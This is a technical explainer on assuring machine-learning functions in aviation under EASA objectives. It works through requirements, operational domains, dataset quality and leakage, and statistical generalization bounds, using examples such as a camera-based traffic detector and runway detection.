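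- **System:** When another aircraft is on a collision course within the operational domain, the system shall report it at least 30 seconds before the closest approach in at least 99% of encounters.
- **ML constituent:** Within the ODD, the constituent's network shall place a correct box on at least 95% of aircraft that appear 9 or more pixels wide, in every distance bin, and shall place no more than one false box per 1,000 images. A box is correct if the area it shares with the reference box is at least half the area that the two boxes cover together.
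- **Data:** The test set shall contain at least 300 encounters for each pairing of aircraft category and distance bin that the ODD allows, none of them from a flight that supplied training or validation images.

The 99% and the 95% can differ because the tracker combines several images, so one missed box need not mean a missed aircraft. Because the requirement applies "in every distance bin", the team cannot hide poor results on distant aircraft behind good results on near ones. The overlap rule is fairly strict for small objects. If both boxes are 9 pixels wide and equally tall, the network's box can be at most 3 pixels off to the side. The limit on false boxes is stricter than it looks because the network may make only one such error in 1,000 images, which contain 54,000 tiles.

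A poor requirement for the same function would be "The system shall reliably detect all aircraft in good visibility." The terms "reliably" and "good visibility" are too vague to test. "All" makes a single miss a violation, and no realistic network could avoid every miss. The requirement sets no maximum distance, so an aircraft 50 kilometres away counts. It also sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that put boxes everywhere would pass.

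"Detect" also needs a definition. In one example from Cima and colleagues, the network assigns a confidence of 0.45 to a fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 to a rotorcraft and 0.1 to "no object". If a detection requires one category to exceed 0.5, the system reports nothing. A rule that adds the two aircraft confidences would report a detection, because they total 0.9. The second rule is clearly better for collision avoidance, but the network's outputs don't determine which rule to use, so an engineer has to specify it in the requirements.

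Some requirements, called derived requirements, have no parent at the level above. For example, the concept of operations doesn't mention tiles, but once engineers cut the image into tiles to limit memory use, they need a requirement for aircraft that straddle two of them. EASA wants the team to validate derived requirements like any others and pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because a design decision such as tiling may create a new way to miss an aircraft.

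The data need their own requirements, beyond the number of encounters. EASA's list includes the data's origin, labelling, accuracy and resolution, protection against corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. It also includes completeness (whether the data cover the whole ODD) and representativeness (whether they do so in the proportions met in operation). The supplier must also specify how software prepares the images in development and in flight. If the flight software masked the propeller and the training software did not, the network would receive images unlike those it learned from.

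### What traces to what

Because a learned function has no line of code to trace to, the supplier traces each requirement through the data and the tests. For the traffic detector, the links in EASA's objectives would look like this:

| Item | What it traces to | How the team supports the link |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | A task or scenario in the concept of operations | Ordinary system-level review |
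| ODD parameter | An operating condition of the system, or a property of the camera | Review by experts on the system and on the ML constituent |
| Requirement on the constituent | A system requirement, unless it is derived | Review, with derived requirements also going to the safety assessment |
| Data requirement | The ODD and the requirements on the constituent | Review before collection starts |
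| Labelled image | A data requirement and the original recording | A reproducible record of every processing step |
| Loss function | The performance measure in the requirement | A written explanation of how lowering one improves the other |
| Test result | A requirement on the constituent | Scores on the test set, separated by condition |

Tracing data up to requirements, like tracing code up to them, can reveal that someone forgot a requirement or that the team is about to teach the network something nobody asked for. For example, a reviewer might find 2,000 labelled images of hot-air balloons when no requirement mentions balloons. Tracing would not reveal that a network had learned to respond to a pattern nobody labelled, such as a smear on the lens.

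Traceability also helps less when a test fails. In conventional code, a programmer can trace a fault to the responsible line and change it. If a network misses distant helicopters, its developer can trace the failure to a requirement and to the helicopter images, but not to a faulty weight. The usual remedy is to add data and retrain, but retraining can change every weight, so the developer needs to recheck results that were satisfactory before.

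### Requirements coverage

Requirements coverage normally means that every requirement has at least one test. Three test cases were enough for the landing-gear horn in the first section. But the requirement to find 95% of aircraft applies across the whole ODD, so a test with a single image could count as coverage while providing almost no evidence that the requirement is met. The supplier also needs to know how much of the ODD has been tested.

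To count this, engineers divide each parameter into bins. A team might choose the following seven parameters for the traffic detector:

- altitude, in 5 bins;
- pitch, in 3 bins of 20 degrees;
- roll, in 6 bins of 20 degrees;
- direction to the other aircraft, in 8 bins of 27.5 degrees;
- distance, in 6 bins;
- category (aeroplane, helicopter or drone), in 3 bins;
- background, such as clear sky, cloud or forest, in 6 bins.

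The number of combinations is 5 × 3 × 6 × 8 × 6 × 3 × 6 = 77,760. At 300 encounters each, the team would need more than 23 million encounters, so it would normally aim for less than full coverage. Combinatorial coverage means covering every combination of values for a few parameters at a time. Covering every pair of values takes at least 8 × 6 = 48 cases, because direction has 8 bins, distance has 6, and each case contains only one pairing of the two. The minimum may be a little higher, since the same cases must also cover the pairs from all the other parameters.

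| Coverage | Items to cover | Fewest possible cases | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every single bin | 37 | 8 | No listed condition is absent from the tests | Failures that need two conditions together, such as a helicopter at long range |
| Every pair | 577 | 48 | The tests include every two conditions together | Failures that need three, such as a distant helicopter against forest |
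| Every triple | 4,911 | 288 | The tests include every three conditions together | Failures that need four or more |
| Every combination | 77,760 | 77,760 | The tests include every listed combination | Failures that depend on differences within a bin, or on an unlisted parameter |

Pairwise testing is efficient for conventional software, where a bug that needs two conditions usually appears whenever they coincide. A network, however, may detect one distant helicopter and miss the next because a tree behind it has a different shape. One success per pair of conditions therefore shows that the team has tested that pair, but provides very little evidence of how often the network fails under those conditions. The 48 cases would also include only 0.06% of the combinations.

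The team can remove impossible or irrelevant combinations, provided that it records the reason. For example, if drones are too small to see in the farthest distance bin, it can remove 77,760 ÷ (6 × 3) = 4,320 combinations. A missing parameter is harder to notice than an unnecessary combination. If nobody listed dirt on the lens as a parameter, every figure in the table could reach 100% without a single dirty lens in the tests. Whether the collected data fill the bins depends on how the team gathers and checks the data.

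### Deriving an ODD for a collision-avoidance network

EASA requires an ODD but does not prescribe how to find its parameters. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a method, which they first released as a preprint in November 2025. They write the operational domain as a table, in a format adapted from a car-industry standard. Each row gives an attribute, its range, and whether the system includes or excludes that range. Developers find the attributes by working through the concept of operations, consulting standards and asking experts. They then derive the ODD in six steps:

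1. Keep the attributes that matter to the function assigned to the network.
2. Convert them into the quantities that the network receives.
3. Add the properties of the sensors, such as position error.
4. Look for further influences by drawing a diagram of the objects in an encounter and by studying standards and existing datasets.
5. Record the expected distribution of each attribute and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it.
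6. Have experts check the result independently.

The team applied the method to PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. It imitates systems that look up their advice in precalculated tables. These tables are so large that they are hard to store on certified avionics, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One part of the system advises on climbing and descending, and another on turning.

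The vertical part uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the ODD extends at most 60 seconds ahead, so the difference can be up to (5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet.

Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for the horizontal part with one from MLEAP, an EU research project on approving machine learning. Their ODD has 18 rows, while MLEAP's has six. The additions include the type of aircraft, without which a dataset could mix helicopters with aeroplanes, and how sharply the pilot's own aircraft can turn. Werner and colleagues also criticise MLEAP's ODD for leaving out units, and they probably misread its maximum speed as a result. They take the figure of 1,200 to be in feet per minute, which is only about 12 knots, but feet per second, or about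 711 knots, is far more plausible.

Adding rows to an ODD does not by itself make it realistic. Werner and colleagues assume zero pilot reaction time and no position error, so, taken literally, their ODD excludes every real flight. They also leave the distribution blank for every attribute that varies, although they fault MLEAP for the same omission. They say the distributions depend on data not yet collected. But distributions copied from the training data would always match it, so independent records of air traffic would be a better source.

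The table format also cannot make one range depend on another, so it could not express a shorter maximum distance for drones, a limit its creators acknowledge. They judged that the method fully met eight of the 11 conditions they had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. That is a reasonable result for a way of organising requirements, but it is not evidence that the resulting network is safe. The inputs were also numbers such as speed and bearing, and the method's creators recommend trying it on a more data-driven case.

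### Specifying what an aircraft looks like

A more basic objection is that a requirement to detect an aircraft in camera images seems incomplete, because nobody can write down which pixels make an aircraft. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background, and that developers will have to define some ODD parameters by their meaning instead of by a number. The usual reply is that data requirements and performance thresholds can substitute for the missing description.

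A supplier can know the correct output for an image without being able to define what an aircraft looks like. If two aircraft fly a planned encounter and both record their positions, the recordings show where the other aircraft was in every image, even when a person labelling the image cannot see it. The team can then check the network's output against the recorded positions.

But a threshold specifies much less about the result for any particular image. Suppose two networks each miss the aircraft in 5% of 5,400 test images, or 270 images. They need not miss the same ones, so their results could differ on as many as 540 images even though both meet the requirement. A network that misses nearly all the gliders can still pass if gliders are rare enough in the test set. The team can add a separate threshold for gliders, but only if someone identifies them as a case to test separately.

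Redman and colleagues warned that the data can also become the de facto requirement. If the dataset has no images of paragliders, a network that ignores them can still score perfectly. But if the concept of operations includes flights near paragliding sites, a reviewer can see that the dataset should include them.

The reply seems good enough for the pilot advisory use, because the pilot is still looking out of the window and engineers can allow for a known rate of misses when they assess the whole system. In the fully autonomous use, no pilot is there to notice the glider, and a threshold gives no assurance about a kind of aircraft that the team forgot to list.

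## Collecting and checking the data

A supplier that cannot write down what an aircraft looks like has to define it through images, so EASA asks for evidence about those images at every stage. EASA sets these objectives for data in Issue 02 of its concept paper:

| Objective | Stage | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Requirements | Write down the quality that the data must have |
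| DM-01 | Collection | Identify sources and collect data that match the ODD |
| DM-02 | Labelling | Make sure the labels meet the data quality requirements |
| DM-03 to DM-05 | Preparation | Define and document the cleaning and conversion of the data |
| DM-06 | Splitting | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Throughout | Verify the data against the requirements at each stage |
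| DM-08 | Final check | Confirm that the ODD and the finished datasets are appropriate |

The proposed Issue 03 renumbers these objectives. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) matches DA-04 to SU-DA-04, DM-07 to SU-DM-06, and DM-08 to both SURK-DA-12 and SU-DA-13. Until EASA adopts the draft, suppliers should plan with the Issue 02 numbers.

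### Requirements and sources

EASA expects data quality requirements to become stricter as the assurance level rises. For a low-criticality function, it might accept a small share of data points appearing in both the training and test sets, but at higher levels it expects none. Another requirement is timeliness, meaning confidence that the data still apply in the period of use, since images recorded ten years ago, for example, would contain few drones.

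Recording encounters in flight is expensive. The example data requirement in the previous section asked for 300 test encounters in each permitted pairing of aircraft category and distance. If the farthest distance bin excludes drones, 17 pairings remain, for a total of 5,100 encounters. Two aircraft that can fly ten planned encounters an hour would need 510 hours in the air for the test set alone.

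Suppliers can also buy data or use open databases, but they must then explain how the source handled the data. Two cheaper options are simulation and augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images by rotating, flipping or cropping them.

### Synthetic runway images

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset for training networks to find a runway from a camera under the aircraft's nose. Its creators started it in 2022 because they could not find an open dataset for the task. The first version combined images from Google Earth Studio with some real footage. In *LARD 2.0*, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025) added four more image sources: Microsoft Flight Simulator, X-Plane, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. They planned 30 images per runway from each source for about 980 runways, or some 147,000 in all, and kept 115,259 after cleaning. Generating the images took about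 100 hours.

Labelling the images also takes little effort. The software sets the virtual camera's position, so it can calculate where the runway's corners fall in the picture. But the labels are right only if the corner coordinates are, and the public database that the team used contains errors of a few metres or more. The image sources also show the same runway in different places. If a label sits 5 metres to one side of a runway 45 metres wide, the two outlines overlap by 40 metres and together cover 50, so a perfect detector would score 0.8 against that label instead of 1.

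To correct the coordinates, the team first trained a network to discard unusable overhead views of the painted stripes at the runway's end, leaving 8,000 of the 12,000 views. A second network located the stripes in those views, and the team calculated the corners from the stripes. The correction probably improves the labels, but a supplier using LARD as certification evidence would also have to account for the errors of these two networks.

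LARD covers a favourable part of the real world. It includes the 260 of the 300 busiest airports that had good imagery, and it assumes visible runway stripes and optimal weather. Runways with snow or worn paint would need other data.

Even within those conditions, simulated images differ from real ones. Real cameras have dirty lenses, sensor noise and vibration, while a renderer may leave patterns that a network learns to rely on. A team can measure the gap by comparing a network's error rate on simulated images kept out of training with its error rate on real images of similar approaches. Pagetti and colleagues trained a detector on all their sources and tested it on cockpit video of a real landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. This is a demanding test, but one sunny landing is too little data to estimate an error rate.

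As an easy early check, a team could train the network on four of the five sources and test it on the fifth. A large drop in performance would suggest that the network may also perform poorly on images from real cameras, although a small drop would not rule this out.

EASA says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. LARD-style images are therefore much better suited to training than to final testing. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing model, such as the collision-avoidance networks trained on precalculated tables. The model's calculated output is the correct answer for these networks, so their labels don't have this kind of simulation gap.

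### When the labels are wrong

People label most real images, following written annotation rules that the supplier creates and reviews. The supplier may hire another company to do the labelling but must still set the quality standard the labels must meet.

Suppose a network decides whether an image tile contains an aircraft, and its true error rate e is 0.1%. In the test set, a fraction q = 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of the network's mistakes. The test counts an error whenever the network and the label disagree. This happens when the network is wrong and the label right, or the reverse:

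measured error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%

Among 100,000 tiles, the test would count 1,098 errors. The network was right in 999 of these, and the other 99 are real mistakes. The test would miss one more real mistake because the label is wrong in the same way.

The team could correct for label errors by solving the formula for e, which gives (measured error − q) ÷ (1 − 2q), but it would need to know q almost exactly. If the true label error were 0.9% and the team assumed 1%, the formula would return a slightly negative error rate.

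A better remedy is to have experts re-examine the 1,098 disagreements, which is far less work than relabelling 100,000 tiles. The team could also check a random sample of about 3,000 labels. If none were wrong, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the label error rate is below 0.1%.

Wrong labels can hide a network's errors as well as make correct outputs look wrong. If annotators consistently miss aircraft only a few pixels wide, the network learns to miss them too, and its output matches the labels in testing. Reviewing only the images where the network and the labels disagree would never find these cases, but checking against the position recordings described earlier would.

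### Splitting by flight or airport

Before splitting the data, the team cleans them by converting units, dealing with missing values and deciding what to do with outliers. Cleaning can introduce errors. For example, a script that deletes every box under 10 pixels wide as a presumed labelling mistake would remove the labels for the most distant aircraft the traffic detector has to find. EASA therefore wants suppliers to make sure the data still meet the quality requirements after each transformation.

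The team then divides the data into the three sets. For safety-related functions, EASA says the test set should have no data point in common with the other two. Taken literally, that rule is too weak for video, because two consecutive frames can be nearly identical and still count as different data points.

Suppose the traffic detector's camera records ten frames a second on 100 flights, and the team assigns each frame at random, 70% to training and 15% to each of the other two sets. Consecutive frames are nearly identical. In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 123 metres per second from 3.7 kilometres, the distance changes by only about 0.3% between frames. The chance that neither the frame before a test frame nor the frame after it is in the training set is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so 91% of test frames have a near-copy in training. Because of this overlap, called leakage, a network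 that misses 12% of aircraft on new flights but 1% on near-copies of its training images would have a measured miss rate of about 1%.

Splitting by flight keeps these near-copies in the same set. The team puts all the frames from 70 flights in the training set and all the frames from another 15 in each of the other sets. Splitting by flight also gives a more accurate idea of how much evidence there is, since thousands of frames from 15 flights contain much less information than the same number from thousands of flights. The team must augment the data after the split, or a flipped copy of a test image may end up in the training set.

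For a landing system, data can leak between the training and test sets even when they come from separate flights, because both flights may approach the same runway. In LARD, the same runway appears in images from all five sources, so a random split would put its Bing version in training and its Google version in the test set. Splitting by runway name is not enough either, because the dataset treats 9L and 27R at Atlanta as separate runways when they are opposite ends of the same strip.

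Which data to hold out for testing depends on what the supplier wants to claim. If the system will land at airports that are not in the data, the test set needs airports that were left out of training. If the approval covers only a fixed list of airports, the same runways may appear in training and testing, but the flights should still be separate and preferably from different seasons. The supplier should choose the split before seeing any results, because the stricter split nearly always gives worse ones.

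### Completeness against representativeness

We can define completeness and representativeness by dividing the ODD into cells, such as "glider, 2 to 3 kilometres away, against cloud". A share pᵢ of real operations and a share qᵢ of the dataset fall into cell i.

- A dataset is complete if every cell that the ODD allows contains at least a required number of examples.
- It is representative if qᵢ is close to pᵢ for every cell and the examples are independent samples.

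EASA asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", which is confusing because the right distribution is usually far from uniform.

A dataset can satisfy both definitions only if it is large enough for the rarest cell. If each cell needs 300 examples and the rarest makes up 0.5% of operations, the team needs 300 ÷ 0.005 = 60,000 encounters. For a cell that occurs once in a million encounters, the team would need 300 million. Teams therefore add rare cases deliberately, which changes the dataset's proportions.

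Suppose gliders make up 0.5% of encounters, and a detector misses 20% of them but only 2% of other aircraft. The table compares two test sets of 10,000 encounters, one in operational proportions and one with extra gliders:

| | Operational proportions | Enriched with gliders |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders | 50 | 1,000 |
| Gliders missed | 10 | 200 |
| Other aircraft missed | 199 | 180 |
| Overall miss rate, unweighted | 2.09% | 3.80% |
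| 95% confidence interval for the glider miss rate | 10% to 34% | 18% to 23% |

The operational set gives the right overall rate but leaves the glider rate very uncertain. The enriched set measures the glider rate well but overstates the overall rate. Multiplying each result by pᵢ ÷ qᵢ corrects the overstatement. A glider result then counts for 0.005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.05, and any other result for 0.995 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.106. The weighted rate is (0.05 × 200 + 1.106 × 180) ÷ 10,000, which is again 2.09%.

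Weighting depends on knowing the operational proportions. Near a gliding club, where gliders might be 5% of encounters, the same detector would miss 2.9% overall. Weighting also can't help with an empty cell, which has no results to weight. The alternative is to keep separate test sets, one in operational proportions for the overall rate and one, with its own pass mark, for each important rare condition. Separate sets are safer for collision avoidance, because the 2.09% average doesn't show the higher miss rate for gliders.

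The training set needs different treatment again, because a network trained on few examples of gliders will not learn much about them. EASA asks for all three sets to be complete and representative. In slides for its AI Days, EASA (2024) called balancing representativeness and diversity "a delicate task". One method it suggests, principal component analysis, favours diversity. The method reduces the data to a two- or three-dimensional plot, which EASA expects the points to fill evenly. A set in true operational proportions would normally fail that check, because common conditions form dense clusters.

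### What MLEAP and later projects found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024 with 1.475 million euros of EU money. In their work on data, they drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect its completeness and representativeness.

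The MLEAP Consortium tested methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks (*MLEAP final report*, 2024). The data included tables of numbers from the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, images, and speech converted into numbers. The speech experiments gave no useful results. The consortium dismissed few of the methods outright, but no single tool was enough for any problem. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret.

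The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what the data lack. This is sensible, but those mistakes should come from the validation set. A team that collects new training data to fix failures on the test set has used the test set for development and needs a new one.

Since then, researchers have tried to replace some of that expert interpretation with numbers. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters with the distributions they expected for each ODD parameter. They began with the chi-squared test, which EASA suggests. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The test is too sensitive for a dataset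 this large, where a split of 50.1% to 49.9% would fail a test for an even split. It also assumes independent samples, which successive rows from one encounter are not.

The team preferred two other measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and Cramér's V. The divergence is the sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q) over all bins, where P is the expected share and Q the observed share. It is zero for a perfect match, and the team treats 0.5 or more as a fail. If the expected split is 50/50 and the data are split 90/10, the divergence is about 0.51. Cramér's V is the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of samples, and the team treats 0.4 or more as a fail.

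The difference in altitude between the two aircraft shows why completeness is not enough. The data covered about 90% of the bins, but most values were within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution extended 2,800 feet in either direction. The divergence of 1.04 was a clear fail, but the team rates the Cramér's V of 0.17 as good.

That second rating is probably a calculation error. For the time to closest approach, Stefani and colleagues report V = 0.0013. Their formula then gives a chi-squared below 4, which would pass easily with 100 bins, but they report that the test rejected those data by many orders of magnitude. The numbers make sense if the calculation also divided chi-squared by 99, one less than the number of bins. Undoing that division raises the V for altitude to about 1.7, so altitude would fail on both measures.

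The failure may not matter, because the simulations were of near-collisions, where small altitude differences are expected, and the team had assumed the target distribution for ordinary operations instead of measuring it. The method also checks one parameter at a time, so it cannot detect missing combinations, such as helicopters at low altitude.

The team leaves such combinations to a second, separate check for completeness. If the developers have to add data after this check, they return to the start. Adding rare combinations changes the proportions that the first check approved, so without weighting the loop may take a very long time to finish. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and providing it becomes a major engineering problem as the number of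 parameters grows.

Christensen and colleagues instead derive the ODD from recorded data. Their method surrounds each recorded condition with a region in which support falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, then combines the regions. If two nearby recordings give a new condition support of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined support is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Areas with low support reveal gaps between recordings. But a kind of weather that nobody recorded falls outside the resulting ODD, so the method cannot establish completeness without an independent description of the conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone does not show that an ODD is appropriate.

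None of this work has removed the need for expert judgement. A supplier can use these measures to find problems but should not present a good score as proof that the data are adequate.

### Configuration control and the final check

The supplier has to keep the datasets under configuration control, as it does the frozen weights. For each version, the supplier records its files, their labels and the software that processed them. A checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. These records help the supplier trace each labelled image to its original recording, as EASA requires. Deliberate tampering with the data, known as data poisoning, comes under EASA's information security objectives. The supplier would also be wise to log every use of the test set.

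DM-07 applies throughout this work, and DM-08 adds a separate data verification step. The W-shaped process places an independent check of the data and learning near the end. For the traffic detector, a reviewer from outside the development team might pick 200 test images at random, trace each to its original recording and rerun the processing to see whether the result matches. The reviewer would also look for flights that appear in more than one data set and recount the encounters in each cell of the ODD.

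DM-08 covers the ODD as well as the data. For example, if most of the missed aircraft turned out to be close to the sun and the ODD had no parameter for the sun's position, the supplier would have to add one, revise the data requirements and collect data from more flights, including new flights for the test set.

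## Estimating performance on unseen inputs

After training the network, the supplier must show how well it will perform on inputs that appear in none of its datasets. A good score on the training images proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Objective LM-04 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is therefore to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Each bound is an upper limit, stated with a level of confidence, on how much worse the network will perform in operation than in development.

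### The generalization gap and LM-04

Suppose the error measure gives 1 for a missed aircraft and 0 for a detected one. For a trained network f, three quantities matter:

- The expected error, E_out(f), is the average error over all the inputs the network could meet in operation, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can measure it directly.
- The empirical error, E_in(f, D), is the average error on a particular dataset D, which the team can calculate.
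- The generalization gap is the difference between the two when D is the training set: G = |E_out(f) − E_in(f, D_train)|.

If a detector misses 1% of the aircraft in its training images and would miss 4% in operation, its generalization gap is 3 percentage points. A network that misses 30% in both cases has no gap but is useless, so the applicant must also show that the error rate in operation meets the requirement.

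The training images are a sample, and an unrepresentative sample can give a misleading estimate. A bound on the gap G therefore takes the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the chance of drawing a sample for which the bound fails. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the team has 99.9% confidence that the gap is below one percentage point. This does not mean the network is right 99.9% of the time. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) avoids the usual names for ε and δ, "accuracy" and "confidence", because both words already have other meanings in certification.

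The applicant proposes the bounds under LM-04 before training starts, then checks them on the test set under a later objective, LM-14. A supplier that buys a ready-made model may rely on the seller's documentation for LM-04, if it is good enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one objective before training and one after. Werner and colleagues point out that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which methods meet EASA's objectives, so the applicant has to choose a kind of bound and justify that choice.

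### Bounds from model complexity

The first CoDANN report, in 2020, examined guarantees from statistical learning theory, which relates performance on a sample to performance on new data. The results were discouraging for large networks. EASA concludes from the report that the bounds are often too large to be useful unless the team has an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter bounds in future. According to Cima and colleagues, the report also discussed how monitoring and filtering during flight would complement such guarantees in the safety assessment.

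The classic bound uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A family with a high d can fit almost anything, including random labels, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence. For N training examples, EASA gives the bound as:

G < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

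The table below applies this formula with δ = 0.001 to the 102-weight toy network from the first section and to a detector with 100 million weights. It sets d equal to the number of weights, which is generous, because d is usually larger in deep networks.

| Training examples | Bound on the gap, toy network | Bound on the gap, large detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.23 | None |
| 1 million | 0.03 | None |
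| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| 10 billion | 0.0004 | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00005 | 0.03 |

With 100 million images, the upper bound on the detector's error in operation is still 83 percentage points above its error in training. The bound is vacuous with a million images, meaning that it allows an error of 100% or more.

A second approach counts models. If the team could have ended up with any of H different models, the lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) give the bound:

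G ≤ √[(ln H + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N]

A detector with 100 million weights of 8 bits each takes 800 million bits to describe, so H is 2 to the power of 800 million. A gap of 0.01 would then require about 2.8 trillion images. Compression reduces H by describing the network in fewer bits. Deleting 90% of the weights would leave about 130 million bits, including the record of which weights remain, and would reduce the requirement to about 440 billion images. To achieve the same gap with a million images, the network would have to fit into about 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

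PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replace this count with a distance. Before looking at the data, the team writes down a probability distribution P over the weights. Training yields another distribution, Q, and the bound on the gap is:

√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. With a million images, the divergence can be at most about 185 for the bound to give a gap of 0.01. Spread over 100 million weights, that allows very little learned information per weight. Another limitation is that the standard form of the bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for each input, but the aircraft carries one fixed set.

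These methods work better on small problems such as recognising handwritten digits, for which researchers have obtained informative bounds. Newer work starts from algorithmic stability, the idea that a network has not memorised its training examples if changing one of them barely changes the result of training. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses formal methods to calculate which weights a training process can reach. Its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other mathematically sound computational methods.

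That work could eventually also help with LM-11, which calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. But its largest demonstrations trained only the final classification stage on top of a language model, which is far from training a complete image detector. It also bounds only the expected gap, which is an average over possible training sets, so a particular frozen network can have a larger gap.

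### Bounds from an independent test set

Complexity bounds are loose because they must hold for every model the team could have trained. If the team freezes the network before testing it on images that played no part in its development, the resulting bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. EASA accepts this alternative for now, but notes that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

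The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples with errors between 0 and 1, the chance that the expected error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n = 6.908 ÷ 0.0002, or about 34,500. Halving the tolerance ε would quadruple the number of samples, while making δ ten times smaller would increase it by only a third.

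Hoeffding's inequality is impractical when the required error rate is very low. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with ε = 0.00001 and 95% confidence would take 15 billion samples. A better method is to calculate the probability of a failure-free test if the network did not meet the requirement. With a true failure rate p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3 ÷ p. The team therefore needs about 300,000 samples with no failures.

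| Claim | Confidence | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| True error at most 0.01 above the measured error | 99.9% | 34,500 |
| True error within 0.01 of the measured error in either direction | 99.9% | 38,000 |
| True error at most 0.01 above the measured error, for the best of 100 models | 99.9% | 57,600 |
| Error rate below 1 in 100,000, with no failures in the test | 95% | 300,000 |
| Error rate below 1 in 100,000, with no failures in the test | 99.9% | 691,000 |

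Hoeffding's inequality also requires more data than necessary at ordinary error rates, because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate near 50%. If a network misses 2% of aircraft in the test, a sharper version of the inequality that uses the measured rate can show that the true rate is below 3% with only about 3,600 samples. However, the team has to guess that measured rate when it plans the size of the test.

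The error measure must also suit the formula. The share of aircraft with a correct box is an average of hits and misses. Many detection benchmarks instead report average precision, which is calculated from the ranking of all the detections together, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Under LM-09, EASA expects the applicant to explain any difference between the measures used for the bound and those used in the final test.

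The tolerance should come from the system's safety target. Pai works this out for a network that warns pilots about "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. He proves that the generalization error equals the probability of failure on a random input if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. He derives a maximum miss rate of 12.4% per image from the safety assessment and requires 10% in testing. He sets ε at half the difference, 0.012, and δ at 0.001. His two-sided formula gives 26,393 independent samples, even though a failure of this function would be only minor.

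Pai suggests that the same procedure could also size the training set. This seems mistaken, because the inequality holds only for a network fixed before the data was drawn. A bound for the training set must again include the complexity terms.

### Picking the best model on the test set

Suppose the team skips the validation set and tests 100 candidates on the same 2,000 test images. Even if every candidate has a true miss rate of 5% of aircraft, the measured rates will vary by chance. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3.8%, so the team would report a miss rate that is too low.

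Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set if it controls the process carefully. To do this, the team divides δ among the candidates so that the bound holds for all of them at once. For 100 candidates, n = ln(100 ÷ 0.001) ÷ 0.0002, or about 57,600. The increase is modest because n grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Changing the network in response to test results is worse than choosing from a fixed list, because each result can lead to a different network. If the team learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, 20 rounds can lead to about a million different networks, and the same calculation gives 104,000 samples. If the developers look at the images that failed, the number of networks they could end up with has no useful limit, and the only safe course is to use a new test set.

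### Video frames are not independent samples

All these figures assume independent samples, but video frames are far from independent. At the traffic detector's ten frames a second, a 30-second encounter yields 300 frames of the same aircraft. A test set of 34,500 frames could come from just 115 encounters.

A simple remedy is to treat each encounter as one sample, whose value is the fraction of its frames in which the network missed the aircraft. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because that fraction lies between 0 and 1. If the encounters in one flight share the same light and dirty lens, the flight should be the sample instead. The table below gives the tolerance for the same 34,500 frames at 99.9% confidence, with ten encounters per flight.

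| What the team treats as independent | Number of samples | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 34,500 | 1 percentage point |
| Encounters | 115 | 17 percentage points |
| Flights | 12 | 54 percentage points |

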